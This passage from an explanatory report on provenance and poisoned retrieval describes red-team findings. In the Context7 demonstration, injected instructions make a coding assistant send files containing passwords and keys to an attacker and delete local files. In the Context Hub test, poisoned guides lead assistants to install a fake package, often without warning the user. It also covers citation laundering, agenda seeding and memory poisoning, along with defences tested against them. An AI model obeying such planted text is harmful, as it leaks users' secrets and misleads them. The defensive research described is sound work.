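Trokhymovych and colleagues present no evidence that any AI system uses the fork, though they report that its founder announced a plan to train language models on it. They also cite Yang and Roberts, who found that models trained on Wikipedia associated political concepts with different adjectives than models trained on a nationally regulated encyclopedia did. Training on the fork could plausibly affect models too, but nobody has measured such an effect.

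### Documentation services that add text

A documentation service can return a faithful copy of a manual along with text that was never in it. Context7, run by Upstash, supplies library manuals to coding assistants through a Model Context Protocol server. It also had a "Custom Rules" field where a library's maintainers could write instructions for the assistant. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports that the service passed these on verbatim, without filtering.

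Anyone with a GitHub account could register a library and fill in the field. In a demonstration by the security company Noma Labs, an assistant that looked up a poisoned entry searched for files containing passwords and keys, sent their contents to the attacker, and deleted local files. The assistant could not reliably distinguish the instructions from the documentation because both arrived through the same trusted server. Noma also warned that attackers could inflate the popularity rankings and trust scores that make a library look credible.

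Noma reported the flaw on 18 February 2026, and Upstash released a fix on 23 February. There is no evidence that anyone used it in a real attack. The US National Vulnerability Database published its record of the flaw, *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026), on 18 August. The record covers Context7 versions up to 2.1.2 and includes a score of 6.4 out of 10, or medium, from the security company VulnCheck. Infosecurity Magazine, however, calls the flaw critical.

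Context Hub, introduced by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, relies on volunteers to submit guides to programming interfaces. Once maintainers accept a guide, coding assistants can fetch it on demand. In LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*, the developer Mickey Shmueli reports a test of what would happen if a maintainer accepted a poisoned guide. Shmueli develops LAP, a rival to Context Hub, so he has an interest in making Context Hub look unsafe. He discloses this and publishes the full results.

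He wrote false guides to two payment services, Plaid and the better-known Stripe. In each guide, he told the assistant to install a software package that didn't exist and to list it as a requirement in the project's standing instructions, a file the assistant reads at the start of later sessions. He served the guides from his own machine, so nothing false reached the public service. Three of Anthropic's models worked through each guide 40 times, at four levels of effort.

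| Model and guide | Put the fake package in the project's code | Added it to the standing instructions | Warned the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, Plaid | 40 of 40 | 35 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Haiku, Stripe | 40 of 40 | 36 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Sonnet, Plaid | 21 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Sonnet, Stripe | 14 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Opus, Plaid | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Opus, Stripe | 0 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 9 of 40 |

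Haiku, the smallest model, used the fake package every time and never mentioned a problem. Sonnet sometimes warned the user about the package but still wrote it into the project. It put the package in the code in 13 of 20 runs at the lowest effort setting and 7 of 20 at the highest.

Opus never put the package in the code, but it sometimes added the package to the Stripe project's standing instructions, a file that developers share along with the code. Like a snapshot of a bad edit, this file would keep the false requirement even if the guide were later corrected, and other people's assistants would go on reading it.

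The test favours the attacker in two ways. Its prompts instructed the models to look up the documentation and follow its setup steps, so a model had to go against its instructions to be cautious. Every run also started with the poisoned guide already in place, so the results don't account for the chance that a maintainer would reject it. The Plaid and Stripe guides differed in structure as well as subject, so the gap between their results may have nothing to do with the models' familiarity with each service. The counts are credible because a script searched the finished files for the package's exact name. They give a fair idea of how these models behave after exposure, but they don't measure how often exposure would occur.

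### Checking a copy

Comparing copies helps only if they are independent. On the day of the bad edit to the dosing page, the 11:00 snapshot and the noon mirror both recorded 400 mg. They would match even if different people ran them with different software. The match would show that the page gave that dose at the time, but not that the dose was right. A capture from 13:00 would differ from both, though nobody had tampered with any of them.

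A 2018 dispute shows how much comparing archived copies can establish. The television host Joy-Ann Reid said someone had fabricated old posts from her blog, and suggested that the Wayback Machine's copies might have been hacked. The Internet Archive found no sign of hacking. DSHR's Blog, in comments added that year, notes that the posts also appeared at the Library of Congress and archive.today. The Library of Congress held the same capture on separate storage, so its copy was evidence only against later tampering. Archive.today had made its own capture and stored it separately, so an attacker would have had to break into that archive as well. This made an attack on the archives very unlikely, but it couldn't rule out a change to the blog itself before either archive saved it. The comparison also relied partly on archive.today, where editors found altered captures eight years later.

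Independent copies can also disappear. During that dispute, a standard exclusion request on the live blog caused the Wayback Machine to hide its captures automatically. Libraries guard against such losses with LOCKSS, a system in which many of them keep their own copies, vote on the correct contents and repair any copy that differs. Voting needs at least three copies, because if there are only two and they differ, libraries can't tell which is right, and a single copy can't be compared with anything. If the original is gone, each irreplaceable link to archive.today depends on a single copy.

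Fetching a page directly from its publisher avoids relying on whoever runs the copy. For software manuals this is usually the best remedy, because the official version is normally online. It would have blocked the false guides in the Context Hub test, since neither Plaid nor Stripe wrote them. It would have helped less against the Context7 attack, in which the attacker could be the library's publisher.

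This remedy fails once the original is gone, and a lapsed address may return a new owner's text. It can also fail while the page is still up. Kirchner and colleagues cite research showing that news sites silently edit articles after publication. The publisher's current page is therefore weak evidence of what an article said last March, and the publisher may have a reason to change the article.

A hash made at capture can expose later changes to the copy, even if the original has disappeared and no other copy exists. If someone had hashed the text of the "Nora" capture before the dispute and kept the hash elsewhere, the new name would have produced a different hash. *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework (2019)* proposes generating such records for archived pages. The records need to be kept outside the archive's control.

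Outsiders can rarely make a reliable hash of an archived page. Aturban and colleagues explain that most archives don't publish their original capture files or the hashes of those files. Outsiders therefore have to hash the replayed page, which often changes for harmless reasons. Some archives provide an unprocessed version, but even that sometimes contains the archive's own changes.

The other weakness is that a hash can only detect changes made after it was computed. A hash made today can't show whether a capture from 2015 has already been altered, or whether the publisher gave the archive's crawler a false page. If a check fails and the original is gone, only a copy of the text stored earlier can show what the page used to say.

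## Records of where a passage came from

A hash can show that a stored page has changed, but a system needs provenance records to find out who changed it and whether anyone had checked the text.

### Four levels of provenance

An operator can keep provenance records for a host, for a page, for the contributor or revision behind a passage, or for a single claim. Suppose the editor who changed 40 mg to 400 mg on the dosing page at 10:00 had opened their account that morning. At 10:30 the records would look like this.

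| Level | What the record shows at 10:30 | Does it reveal the bad edit? |
|---|---|---|
| Host | An approved medical reference site | No |
| Page | An old article that many other sites link to | No |
| Contributor or revision | A new account changed the dose half an hour ago, and nobody has reviewed it | Yes |
| Single claim | The sentence cites the regulator's label, which gives 40 mg | Yes |

A system that trusts the whole host accepts the wrong dose. Holding back unreviewed changes by new accounts would stop it, but would also delay a newcomer's genuine correction and let through a trusted editor's mistake. Checking the claim against its source would address both problems, though a person or program has to open the source and read it.

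The revision record has to describe the passage, not just the page. If a bot fixes a comma at 10:20, it becomes the author of the latest revision, and a system that checks only that revision will attribute the 400 mg figure to a reliable bot. The software has to go back through the history to the edit that introduced the number.

Many defences judge a passage only by the site that hosts it. A survey by Luo and colleagues describes one called AuthRank, which scores sources by their links, much as PageRank does, and assumes that high-scoring sources are hard to corrupt. That assumption fails for any well-linked page that strangers can edit. A better host label would also record how easily outsiders can add text to the site. The survey cites a study that estimated this for sources on Japanese and American politics and found that AI answers often cited sources that outsiders could easily add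 text to.

### False answers with respectable citations

A citation should record where a single claim came from. But in many systems the model writes citations like any other text, by predicting the next word, so the source it cites may not be the one that led it to the claim. In *CiteShade*, Guo (2026) tested an attack that exploits this to make a model give a false answer and credit it to a trusted source that doesn't support it. Guo calls this citation laundering.

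The attacker controls one of the sources the system retrieves and can write anything in it, like someone who maintains a single page. The attacker can't change the question, the model, the search or the other sources. At least one of those other sources still supports the right answer. The falsely credited source is one a careful reader would consult.

For the attack to succeed, the system has to retrieve the attacker's page, the model has to accept the false answer, and the citation has to point to the trusted source. Guo's strongest version used ordinary encyclopedic prose without any instructions to the model. It relied on the fact that models tend to repeat a source label that appears beside a claim and to cite sources in some list positions more often than others, neither of which has much to do with evidence. With no attack, one model cited the second source in the list in 25% of its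 answers and the first in 6%.

Guo gave six small open-weight models three sources for each question, one of which was the attacker's. The results below are for 100 questions from one of two test sets.

| Model | Cited the trusted source, no attack | Gave the false answer, under attack | Gave it and cited the trusted source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 1% | 48% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25% | 68% | 13% |
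| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 80% | 9% |
| Phi-4-mini | 41% | 88% | 27% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% | 30% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 36% | 85% | 64% |

The 68% in the paper's abstract is one model's rate of false answers. The same model laundered the citation in only 13% of cases. Getting these models to give false answers was much easier than controlling which source they cited.

Guo concludes that a model's vulnerability depends on how readily it cites. The table supports this mainly for models that almost never cite, since they can rarely launder anything. The pattern is weak among the others. Qwen3-8B cited the trusted source often but rarely laundered, while Gemma cited it less often and laundered the most. With 100 questions per model, a difference of a few points could be noise, but these gaps are far larger.

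The test setup is also quite different from that of a deep-research agent, which reads dozens of pages instead of three. The false pages would probably be retrieved, since an ordinary retriever placed them in its top five results 97% of the time in a collection of about 500 documents. But a small model with three sources has little evidence to weigh against a confidently worded false one.

### Removing one source at a time

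Guo's defence tries to find out which source actually produced the answer. It is counterfactual, meaning that it compares the answer with what the model would have written without a given source:

1. The model answers from all the sources, and the software notes which source b it cites.
2. The software removes one source i, runs the model again, and measures how much the probabilities of the words in the answer change. It ignores the citation markers. The measure is Δ(i) = KL(p with all sources ‖ p without source i), where KL is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.
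3. It repeats this for every source and computes a gap, max Δ(i) − Δ(b). The gap is zero if the cited source had the most influence, and positive if another source had more.
4. It flags the answer if the gap exceeds a threshold, set beforehand so that about 95% of clean answers fall at or below it.
5. For a flagged answer, it removes the most influential source and asks the model to answer again.

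This cut laundering from 13% to 7% on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but wrongly flagged 15% of the other answers that had citations. It cut laundering from 13% to 3%, with 6% false alarms, against a cruder version of the attack that openly instructed the model. Accuracy on clean questions stayed the same. After a flag, the second attempt recovered the right answer about 40% of the time.

The defence missed seven of the 13 laundered answers because the trusted source had the most influence in those seven, which made the gap zero. Guo counts these citations as honest. Under the stricter definition, which requires the attacker's source to be the main cause, laundering falls from 13% to 5%. That definition suits the detector better than the reader, because someone who opens the trusted source won't find the false answer there, whichever source had more influence on the wording.

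An attacker who knows about the defence can do better by quoting the trusted source, which makes that source influence the answer. Laundering rose from 13% to 21% in this test, and 12% remained after the defence. The method also did not work on models that cite more freely. Even without an attack, Phi-4-mini and Qwen3-4B often cited something other than the most influential source. A threshold set to allow for this caught nothing, and a threshold of zero wrongly flagged 28% to 45% of answers.

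The number of model runs is another limit. A system with k sources needs k + 1 runs, which is four in this test but 101 for a report built on 100 pages.

A simpler check is to have a second model judge whether the cited source supports the claim. This can detect laundering in principle, because laundering, as Guo defines it, requires that the cited source doesn't support the answer. Guo argues that it can't, because the second model reads only the cited source, not the false one. In Guo's test, the check rejected most of the laundered citations, but it also rejected 59% of legitimate ones, mostly in sentences that only stated where information came from and made no claim to check. A checker that matched each citation to the right claim might do far better. It still wouldn't help when the answer openly cites the poisoned page, since that page supports the false claim.

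### Who introduced the idea

Guo's method searches the pages the model has already read for the source of an answer, but a page can also influence what a deep-research agent reads next. Luo and colleagues tested this in their survey of such agents, using 3,520 research runs in an offline test environment.

The researchers invented five products in each of 20 real categories, such as portable power stations, and had a language model write 18 ordinary web pages per category. One product was best on three of four buying criteria. The attacker wanted the third-best product to come first and could add three pages on three new domains. In the attack, which the researchers call agenda seeding, one page was a sensible buying guide that agreed with the other reviews but introduced an invented performance measure. The other two reported that the attacker's product led on that measure. None of the three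 pages contained instructions to the AI or claimed that the product was the best overall.

The agents named the attacker's product as their top pick in 16% of reports, and in 28% when each category had only six ordinary pages. With three pages that simply praised the product, the figures were 0% and 6%, because the agents found plenty of reviews that disagreed. No review contradicted the invented measure, because none mentioned it. The agents searched for the measure in later rounds in 72% to 88% of runs, and at least 96% of their reports discussed it.

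Models differed greatly in how often they then picked the attacker's product. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash mentioned the measure in every report but picked the product in only 2.5% of them, or 7.5% when there were fewer ordinary pages. Qwen3.8-Flash picked it in 22.5% of reports, or 47.5% with fewer ordinary pages, and Kimi-K3 picked it in 30% in both cases.

Pages that an agent finds by searching for an invented term will naturally mention the term, so they aren't independent evidence that it matters. The researchers built a defence on this observation, called provenance tagging:

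1. The software keeps track of which sites have mentioned each named concept, meaning an acronym or a capitalised phrase.
2. If a follow-up search depends on a concept that only one site has mentioned so far, the software tags the search as prompted by a single source.
3. Pages that the agent first reaches through that search carry the tag into its notes and into the writing of the report.
4. The agent has instructions not to let its conclusion rest on a criterion or claim that only tagged pages support.

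They compared tagging with three other defences, using Qwen and DeepSeek, with 160 runs for each figure.

| Defence | Right top pick, no attack | Attacker's product on top | Right top pick, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20.0% | 73.1% |
| Detecting hidden instructions | 100% | 20.0% | 73.1% |
| Dropping searches that stray from the question | 100% | 20.0% | 75.0% |
| Telling the agent to verify everything | 86.2% | 8.8% | 66.2% |
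| Provenance tagging | 100% | 15.0% | 78.1% |

Telling the agent to verify everything reduced the attacker's success the most, but largely because the agent refused to choose. Under attack, an agent with this instruction gave the right answer less often than one with no defence at all. Tagging reduced the attacker's success less but left users better off, and it added only about 1% to the text processed per report.

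Tagging took effect in only 21% of the attacked runs. The agent's general searches in the first round had often already found the attacker's pages about the measure, so no later search needed a tag. An attacker can also avoid the tag deliberately. When the researchers introduced the measure on two sites instead of one, tagging lowered the attacker's success only from 18.8% to 17.5%, or from 30 runs to 28, a difference that chance could easily explain.

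The tags are weak because they count hosts, and one person can register two domains. The agent needs a count of the separate people or organisations that had the idea. The invented championship fooled chatbots in the same way. Luo and colleagues suggest checking links between publishers, page histories and the dates on which a term first appeared. An invented measure that appears on three new sites in the same week should look suspicious even if the sites have different names.

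The percentages come from tests on a small artificial web, using a basic search method and models with their extended reasoning turned off, so they can't be used to predict how often attacks would succeed against a commercial product. The comparison between the defences is more informative because they were all tested on the same pages.

### Ranking by trust label

A system can also use provenance earlier, when it decides which passages the model will see. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested this on Aegis, software from his own company that stores memories for AI agents. Aegis labels each memory by the channel it came through, regardless of whether the memory is true. Conversation with the user counts as internal, while web pages and the output of outside tools count as untrusted.

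The test used 120 questions about long chat histories, each with about 250 stored exchanges. For every question, Karunanidhi added three short exchanges that stated a wrong answer in ordinary words, 360 in all, or about 1.2% of the collection. Accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. A filter that caught 83% of hidden instructions in another test accepted all 360 added exchanges, because their only flaw was that they were false.

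The remaining defence was the ranking. Leaving out some minor terms, Aegis scores a memory as

score = w_s · similarity + w_t · trust

where similarity measures how closely the memory matches the question, and trust is 0.7 for internal memories and 0 for untrusted ones. An internal memory therefore stays ahead of an untrusted one as long as the untrusted one's advantage in similarity is smaller than

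0.7 · w_t / w_s

With the software's default weights, w_t = 0.15 and w_s = 0.60, this margin is 0.175. The false memories reused the wording of the questions and had an advantage of 0.32, which easily exceeded the margin. Accuracy was 31.7%, about the same as with no defence. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to w_t = 0.35 and w_s = 0.45, which widened the margin to 0.544. Accuracy rose to 47.5%, still far below the original 85%.

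That improvement came under unusually favourable conditions. The untrusted memories in the test were exactly the false ones, so the label effectively identified which memories were false. A program that deleted everything untrusted would have looked like an excellent defence, because it would have lost nothing useful. Karunanidhi recognised this and ran two more tests.

| Material labelled untrusted | Label ignored | Old weights | Corrected weights |
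|---|---|---|---|
| False memories only | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| False memories and harmless ones | 31.7% | Not tested | 70.0% |
| The evidence needed for the answers, with no false memories | 85.8% | Not tested | 4.2% |

In the second row, about 94% of the untrusted memories were harmless, and the defence still worked. But the harmless ones came only from exchanges that didn't contain the answers, so the untrusted memories were still not useful for answering. Ranking them lower therefore did no harm and even removed some distractions, which makes the 70% a best case.

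In the third row, the label was on something the system needed, so no evidence reached the model for any of the 120 questions. The model usually responded that it didn't know, which is better than a confident wrong answer.

The corrected weights kept out all of the honest but untrusted evidence in the third test, while 8.8% of the memories retrieved in the first test were still false ones written to get through the ranking. Karunanidhi's argument that the weights shut out untrusted material altogether therefore holds for the third test but not the first. Aegis retrieves 15 memories per question, so a false memory only had to outrank the fifteenth-best internal one, and imitating the question helped it do so.

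Whether the corrected weights are worth using depends on how common attacks are and how often the evidence is untrusted. Assuming the weights do no harm when the evidence is trusted, a rough calculation from these results shows that if attackers target every question, the weights help as long as fewer than about 40% of questions depend on untrusted evidence. That limit drops to about 2% if attackers target one question in ten.

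Many systems that combine a company's own files with web pages will be over the lower limit, because the missing answer is often on the web. But if a system reads only the web and every page has the same untrusted label, the label can't change the ranking.

Karunanidhi proposes a quota instead, which would limit how many untrusted passages reach the model but always leave room for some. He hasn't built or tested it. Any such scheme also relies on labels that attackers can't change. He cites work in which Yedidel Louck argues that attackers often can change them, for example when an agent summarises a web page and saves the summary as its own. The false dose would then be labelled internal, and a ranking that favours internal memories would favour it.

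### What a signature proves

A digital signature prevents one kind of tampering with labels. To sign a text, a publisher computes its hash and processes the hash with a private key, a number that only the publisher has. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text. A certificate links the public key to a name, and a time-stamp from an outside service shows that the signed text existed by a certain time.

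Unlike a stored hash, a signature check accepts honest corrections, because the publisher can sign every new version. Suppose the site with the dosing page signed each version automatically.

| Event | Does the signature check out? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger changes the dose to 400 mg on the site | Yes | The system accepts the wrong dose |
| An editor repairs the page at 12:30 | Yes | The system accepts the correction |
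| A mirror changes the dose in its copy | No | The system can reject the copy |
| A new owner takes over the lapsed domain | No, without the old key | The system can reject the new text |
| A copy is two years old and the dose has since been lowered | Yes | The system accepts an outdated dose |

A signature therefore lets readers detect changes made to a text after it leaves the publisher, but not mistakes or bad edits made before that. If the blog had signed its posts, the signatures would have exposed the altered names in archive.today's captures. A signature on an encyclopedia article couldn't show that the article was true, or that nobody had vandalized it before it was signed.

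An attacker who alters a signed page can also delete the signature and pass the result off as ordinary unsigned text. Signatures therefore do little to protect a system that accepts unsigned text, unless the system knows that a particular publisher always signs.

### Content Credentials for text

One standard for signing comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that started with images and video. Its signed records are called Content Credentials. *Content Credentials Explained* (C2PA, 2025) describes three parts: assertions, which are statements about the content and its history; a claim that ties the assertions to the signer; and the signature. One required assertion contains a hash of the content, so the record no longer matches the content after any alteration. Another lists actions such as "created" or "edited".

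The group states that a credential doesn't guarantee that its provenance data is true. A checker confirms that the record is well formed and unaltered, that it belongs to this content, and that the signer's certificate comes from an authority on an approved list. "Trusted" here means something close to "properly identified". On its own, such a credential is a host-level label backed by much better evidence.

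The standard allows custom assertions, so a wiki could sign the revision number, the editor's account and whether a reviewer had approved the text. The 400 mg version would still have a valid signature, but the signed record would show a new account and no review, and a system could wait before using it. Credentials can also list "ingredients", the earlier material that went into a piece of content. A research agent could in principle use this to list the pages behind a report, though the list wouldn't show which page supported which sentence.

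C2PA explains that a credential without a time-stamp becomes invalid when its certificate expires, which is a practical problem for long-lived pages. A publisher can add the time-stamp later, but only before the certificate expires. If an archive waits too long, the signatures on its genuine pages can fail the check.

Attaching a credential to text is harder than to a photograph, because plain text has no separate place to store extra data. Version 2.4 of the standard offers three methods, according to Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. Encypher maintains this software and sells related services.

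- For web pages, the credential goes in the page's header, or the header contains a link to it.
- For source code and similar files, a comment or an introductory block holds a link to the credential or the credential itself.
- For plain text, the software converts the credential into invisible characters and adds them at the end.

*c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation for another software library, notes that the standard reserves the invisible characters for cases where nothing else is feasible. Publishers can also store credentials in a separate repository, as C2PA's developer guidance describes.

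In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, Constable and Hadley (2026) object to the invisible characters. They raised the matter with the technical committee for Unicode, the standard that gives every written character a number, eight days after C2PA (2026) issued version 2.3 on 5 January. The scheme uses 256 characters meant to select a variant of the character before them, and Constable and Hadley argue that using them to store data breaks Unicode's rules. They concede that the design probably won't disrupt searching or the display of text. They also suggest that the scheme may have seemed urgent because the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable form. Marking what a chatbot wrote is a different task from proving that an encyclopedia page is genuine, even if the same format can do both.

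A retrieval system can't verify a page's signature from a passage alone, because the signature covers the whole document. Extracting the main text discards the header that contains the credential, and a single passage won't match a hash of the whole document. The software therefore has to check the signature when it fetches the page and then keep its own record of which passages came from that page.

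Publishers are still trying out content credentials. In October 2026, the UK government described its own use of them as a trial in Government Communications' *Content Credentials*.

More detailed records can also expose people. In an August 2026 article on the technology site Techdirt, Masnick describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary maker enters her name, email address and country when she installs her editing software, because her distributors require credentials. She later wants to send footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously, but the file might identify her. Recording which account contributed each passage of a wiki needn't carry this risk, because an account's age and past edits are useful even if nobody knows who owns it.

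### Public logs

A signature shows that a publisher issued a version, but not which other versions the same publisher has signed. A public log can show those other versions. Anyone can read the log, and its keeper can add entries but can't change old ones without being noticed.

Software projects already use such logs. The download page for Encypher's library lists each file's SHA-256 hash and its entry number in Sigstore, a public log for software releases. The attached record identifies the code repository, the exact commit and the automated process that built the file. That would expose a file built from a stranger's fork, even one with a convincing name. The record doesn't show that the code is safe.

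A log containing the hash of each wiki revision would make it difficult for a host, or a new owner of the host, to return different text under an old revision number. It would also give each text a date that the publisher couldn't change afterwards, which would help establish which of two agreeing pages came first. The 400 mg revision would also have a valid, permanent entry, so a system would still need a record that editors had rejected it.
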